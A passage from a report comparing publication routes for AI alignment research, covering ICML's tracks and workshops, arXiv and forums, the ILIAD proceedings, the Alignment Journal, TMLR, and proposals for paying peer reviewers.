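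Public reviews cover too few rejected papers to fill the gap. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* has review data for 3,422 of that year's 12,107 submissions, but only 162 of these are rejected papers. It lacks reviews for nearly 8,700 other submissions that ICML did not accept. The 162 are also unlikely to be typical, because authors who feel badly treated may be more willing to make their reviews public.

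ICML's organisers could do much better with records they already hold. They sort papers into eight broad areas, and in 2026 they drew award candidates from every area partly "to compensate for differences in standards across areas". This suggests the chairs believe reviewers are stricter in some areas than in others. Acceptance rates by area would be a start, but they would need finer labels to separate safety from fairness and privacy, and conceptual safety work from other safety work.

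### The position paper track

Papers that argue for a position have their own track at ICML. Wagstaff (2024) announced it in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* as a new place for papers that make a compelling case for wider discussion. ICML's 2026 rules require the title to begin with "Position:" and state the position, and the main text to include an "Alternative Views" section that answers credible opposing views. Authors should also say who should act on the position and how.

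Reviewers in the position paper track judge how well a paper supports its position, how much the issue matters and whether it is likely to start a constructive discussion. ICML tells them not to comment on whether they agree. The track removes several obstacles that conceptual work meets in the main track, since a position paper needs no new result and can rest on reasoning. Authors do not have to supply a reviewer either. However, the page limit is the same, and papers must give part of that space to opposing views.

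The 73 acceptances of 2025 and the 743 submissions of 2026 come from different years, so they can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. When NeurIPS tried a similar track in 2025, it received nearly 700 submissions, fully considered 496 and accepted 40, about 8% of those considered. NeurIPS deliberately kept acceptances low, so its rate is a poor guide to ICML's.

Safety papers have done well in the ICML track. In 2025 the conference chose *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, by Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, for an oral presentation (dblp, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025). In 2026 Ball and Hackemann's *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) won the track's top award.

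Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to stop a model from producing harmful output also work for censorship and manipulation. Whoever controls the training decides what counts as harmful, so better alignment methods also give a government or company better control over what people read. They match current techniques to possible and actual cases of misuse. They consider the danger urgent because people increasingly get information from AI, economic power is unequal, and politics is shifting towards authoritarianism. They also propose ways to reduce the risk.

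The track's two chairs read all the papers that area chairs had nominated and separately ranked them in almost the same order. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the chairs valued the real-world evidence in Ball and Hackemann's paper and the breadth of its argument, which applies to any authority rather than to one country or company. They also liked its challenge to researchers who assume that their work is a force for good. An argument about alignment can therefore win ICML's top award for position papers, even when it criticises alignment researchers.

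Ball and Hackemann's argument differs from most conceptual alignment work, though, because it discusses existing methods, cites real cases and recommends action. A paper that tries to define agency, or to work out how an ideal reasoner should treat its own future changes of mind, may not lead to any recommendation. Some authors could recast such a paper as advice, for example that researchers should stop using a confused definition. Otherwise, ICML's rules send technical research that does not advocate a position back to the main track, where it again needs experiments or sound theory.

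## Workshops, arXiv and the alignment field's own venues

ICML lets authors post a preprint, a paper that has not been through peer review, on servers such as arXiv and give talks about the work while the paper is under review. The anonymous version that reviewers read must not refer to the public version with the authors' names. ICML also accepts submissions already presented at workshops without formal proceedings. It does not accept submissions that have already been published in a journal or formal proceedings, or that another conference or journal is reviewing at the same time.

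ICML's call for papers does not mention forum posts. Presumably ICML treats them like preprints, in which case the same idea could appear on LessWrong, then on arXiv, then at a workshop and finally at ICML. The main risk is to anonymity, since in a small field a reviewer may well have read the post and know who wrote it.

Nobody appears to have measured how much safety research never moves beyond arXiv or forums. Counting posts and preprints would not give a reliable answer, because one piece of work can exist in several forms under different titles, and many posts are sketches that their authors never meant to publish formally. Following a sample of safety preprints for a few years to see where each one ended up would work better.

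### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Review | Formal standing | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML main track | About three months to a decision, one deadline a year | Usually three or four reviewers and an area chair | Archival | Machine learning researchers |
| ICML workshop | About five weeks in one 2026 case | Varies; at least three reviewers in another case | Usually non-archival | Specialists in the topic |
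| arXiv | Usually days | Moderators check submissions, but there is no peer review | Citable preprint | Researchers in many fields |
| Online forum | Immediate | Public comments, if anyone writes them | None in academia | Mostly people already interested in alignment |
| Traditional journal | Often many months | Reviewers chosen by an editor, often over several rounds | Archival | The journal's own discipline |

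Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, who are founding the Alignment Journal, criticize the existing venues in *An Alignment Journal*, a post from April 2026. They argue that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. They say machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. In their view, workshops filter submissions poorly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication to help their careers. They add that preprints and forum posts spread quickly, but only the most popular get deep expert review.

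The founders have a reason to stress the faults of rival venues, but ICML's own workload figures support the charge that its reviewers are rushed. The charge about capabilities fits less well with the rapid growth in safety papers at these conferences, although that growth has mostly been in empirical work. Cost is now less of an objection to the main track. Since 2026, authors have been able to publish an accepted paper without travelling, provided one of them buys a virtual registration.

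### Safety workshops at ICML 2026

Workshops are one- or two-day meetings on a single topic. ICML's two workshop chairs received 247 proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. According to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026), the chairs made the selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They cut the list to about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, and then compared those on similar topics. They acknowledge that the last cuts partly reflected their personal taste. A safety topic can therefore go a year without a workshop even if nobody found fault with the proposal.

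At least five of the 44 dealt largely with safety, going by their titles and the descriptions that ICML published:

- Mechanistic Interpretability, whose previous edition, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people.
- Technical AI Governance Research, on tools that help people govern AI, such as evaluations, safeguards and access controls.
- Pluralistic Alignment, on aligning AI with the conflicting values of different groups.
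- Agents in the Wild, on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Trustworthy AI for Good, which brings safety researchers together with people who work on policy and social uses of AI. Its call for papers, on the AI4GOOD workshop's *ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026) page, includes red-teaming, auditing and alignment methods.

Several other workshops overlapped with safety. Failure Modes in Agentic AI asked for reproducible ways to trigger failures and fixes that others could verify, and it welcomed strong negative results. Philosophy Meets Machine Learning may have suited conceptual work better than the main track did. Its organisers wanted researchers to check whether the mathematical objectives behind words like "explainability" and "reliability" match philosophers' accounts of those concepts.

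No submission or acceptance numbers for these workshops appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how selective they were. Their rules show how they fit around the main conference. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) lists a submission deadline of 8 May and decisions on 12 June. The workshop was non-archival and took unpublished work, papers that ICML had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS. An author whose paper ICML rejected on 30 April could therefore submit it to the workshop the following week, present it in Seoul in July and have it under review at NeurIPS in the meantime.

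Some workshops have a substantial review process. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) promised double-blind review with at least three reviewers per paper, not far below the main track's average. It received so many submissions that it adopted ICML's reciprocal reviewing rule, requiring authors to supply one reviewer per submission.

Researchers can also meet without going through ICML. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, held an *Alignment Workshop* in Seoul on 6 July, the day ICML opened. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes it as a gathering where academics, industry researchers and policy experts discuss the risks of artificial general intelligence.

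### Whether to seek peer review at all

Alignment researchers have disagreed about peer review for years. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong, exists partly because its founders preferred a forum to a journal. Oliver Habryka and colleagues explained in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in Pablo 2022, on the Effective Altruism Forum).

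The claim about speed is easy to accept, but the claim about comprehensiveness is more doubtful. *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a post on the same forum, argues that researchers who publish only there or on arXiv can find it very hard to get deep feedback. A commenter with a few physics publications doubted that journals would do better. They said the only useful thing a reviewer had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo, and that everything else had been gatekeeping. This is one person's experience in another field, but many ICML authors would recognise it.

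The stronger objection is that turning a post into a conference paper takes time its author could spend on research. Worse, authors may start to choose problems because they are publishable. If peer review halved the important research someone did, better presentation would hardly make up for it. Those who object can add that university researchers already carry ideas from the forums into the academic literature, and that talks, emails and clear blog posts can reach outsiders too.

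However, the author does most of the work of writing a paper while much of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only whether a paper is worth their own time will publish less than would be best for the field. Outside reviewers may recognise an old idea that forum readers, who tend to share the author's vocabulary and assumptions, might miss. Explaining an argument to outsiders can also expose a gap that friendly readers had filled in for themselves. People early in their careers, especially those without a doctorate, have few ways besides publishing papers to show strangers that their work is sound.

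Much of this disagreement is about writing papers, not about having them reviewed. An author who writes a proper preprint has already done most of the work of clarifying the argument and searching the literature, and anyone can read and cite the result. Submitting it to ICML adds reviewers' comments and, if the paper is accepted, a noisy mark of approval that still matters to employers and funders who cannot judge the work themselves. An established researcher with a good network could reasonably stop at arXiv, but a newcomer has more to gain from submitting to ICML.

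### The Proceedings of ILIAD

The organisers of ILIAD tried to combine the two approaches. About 120 people attended the first conference, in Berkeley in August and September 2024, and the organisers later published nine of its workshop papers. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that this took more than eight months, though the organisers thought it should take two at most. In 2026, ICML took about as long to go from its submission deadline to published proceedings, but it told authors its decisions much sooner and published hundreds of times as many papers.

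The organisers received enough submissions and were happy with the quality, but they had more trouble with reviewing. They assigned papers to reviewers at random, which produced poor matches. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and reviewing was a burden because it was not the main priority for any of them. ICML has struggled with all of these problems too, so having organisers who care about alignment is not enough to solve them. Random assignment was an avoidable mistake, though, and ICML's system of bids and affinity scores exists to prevent it.

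For the second issue, tied to the August 2025 conference ODYSSEY, they changed the incentives. A reviewer could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract". The abstract is a short public guide to a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and it suggests who would benefit from reading the paper. Reviewing came to about $850 per paper, based on 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each plus the abstract.

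By April 2026 reviewers had written abstracts for accepted papers, and the organisers were very pleased with them. Authors and reviewers had little conflict over the wording, which the organisers had worried about. First reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to follow up after the conference, and the organisers could not separate the effect of offering pay from that of the conference deadline. They had not yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

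The Proceedings is non-archival, so authors can publish the same paper elsewhere before or after. Submitting to it takes little extra work for someone who also wants to try ICML, but it is less useful to someone who needs a formal publication.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is meant to provide that formal publication. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, work with eight senior editors, including the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy. The journal is archival and has philanthropic funding for its first year.

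The Alignment Journal's scope is nearly the opposite of what ICML mostly publishes on safety. Its editors want papers whose main claim would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The contribution could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", so careful verbal arguments have a clearer route there than in ICML's main track. Editors judge whether a paper is correct, whether it improves understanding and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They do not require strict novelty, so a good synthesis can qualify, and they want more negative results, including failed attempts at formalisation.

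Editors will normally reject benchmark papers, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and interpretability results with no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading AI systems, but many of the interpretability and red-teaming papers that ICML accepts would not reach review.

In September 2026 the editors of *The Alignment Journal* were inviting selected authors to submit, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that submissions were open to all. Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published. One is about when a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can still keep another AI safe, and another presents a model of how optimising for an imperfect version of human values can end in catastrophe. The four papers needed nine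 reviewers in total and had three. This is weak evidence about a journal on the day it opened to all, but ICML and ILIAD also found it difficult to recruit reviewers.

### Paying and choosing reviewers

The April plan proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. The founders gave one possible formula:

payment = ($100 + $20 per page) × 2 if the review is excellent + $100 for each week early + $300 for the reviewer abstract

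The base rate for reviewing a 20-page paper is $500. A standard review delivered one week before the four-week deadline would earn $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early by the reviewer who also writes the abstract would earn $1,500: $1,000 for the review, $200 for speed and $300 for the abstract. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

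Editors can invite reviewers whom the author suggests, though typically no more than one per paper. The journal also shows submitted papers publicly so that researchers can volunteer to review them, and its founders have been experimenting with language models that recommend reviewers. Asking for volunteers should bring in people who want to read the paper. ICML's bidding has the same aim, but only within its own reviewer pool. Some volunteers will be the author's friends or rivals, and reviewers know who wrote the paper, so editors will have to watch for conflicts of interest. ICML's anonymity makes such conflicts harder to act on.

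The founders say that paying reviewers might make people less willing to review as a service, look suspicious to other academics, or lead to arguments about which reviews were excellent. They also say editors might favour people they know. The formula increases the risk of arguments and favouritism, because the editor's verdict on quality is worth $500 in the example, more than any other bonus. A second person could make that judgement, or reviewers could rate each other, which the founders mention as an option.

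The speed bonus may also target the wrong stage of the review. It applies to the first report, which reviewers already delivered promptly for ODYSSEY, but not to the later discussion, where they were slow. The founders noticed the delay and suggested tying pay to the whole conversation, but their sample formula doesn't do this.

The founders say some reviewers cannot take the money, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, as well as foreign students on education visas. They offer to give the fee to a charity of the reviewer's choice instead, but concede that this is a much weaker incentive. This is awkward for a journal that depends on a small number of experts, some of whom work for governments. The founders say they will change or drop the payments if the payments do harm, which is sensible, but they would then need another way to get careful reviews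 quickly.

### TMLR and the problem of growth

Authors who want a journal with a broader scope than the Alignment Journal can try *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). It takes submissions all year, and acceptance depends more on whether a paper's claims are correct than on how important they seem. That could help a safety author whose ICML reviewers found the work sound but the problem unconvincing.

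TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow work that has appeared on arXiv or at a non-archival workshop, but not an expanded version of a conference paper, so an ICML paper cannot later be expanded for TMLR. The Alignment Journal will consider expanded conference papers, including those from ICML, if they go much deeper than the original.

Growth has also strained TMLR. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) reported in *2024 TMLR Annual Report* that submissions had risen from roughly 100 to about 150 a month. The number of action editors, who manage the review of each paper, had doubled to 418, but the number of reviewers had fallen from 2,098 to 2,026. After submissions surged again, TMLR introduced submission quotas in July 2026.

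The Alignment Journal is far from having that problem, and its editors can reject unsuitable papers before paying reviewers. But if it ever sent 150 papers a month to reviewers at $3,000 per paper, reviewing would cost $5.4 million a year.
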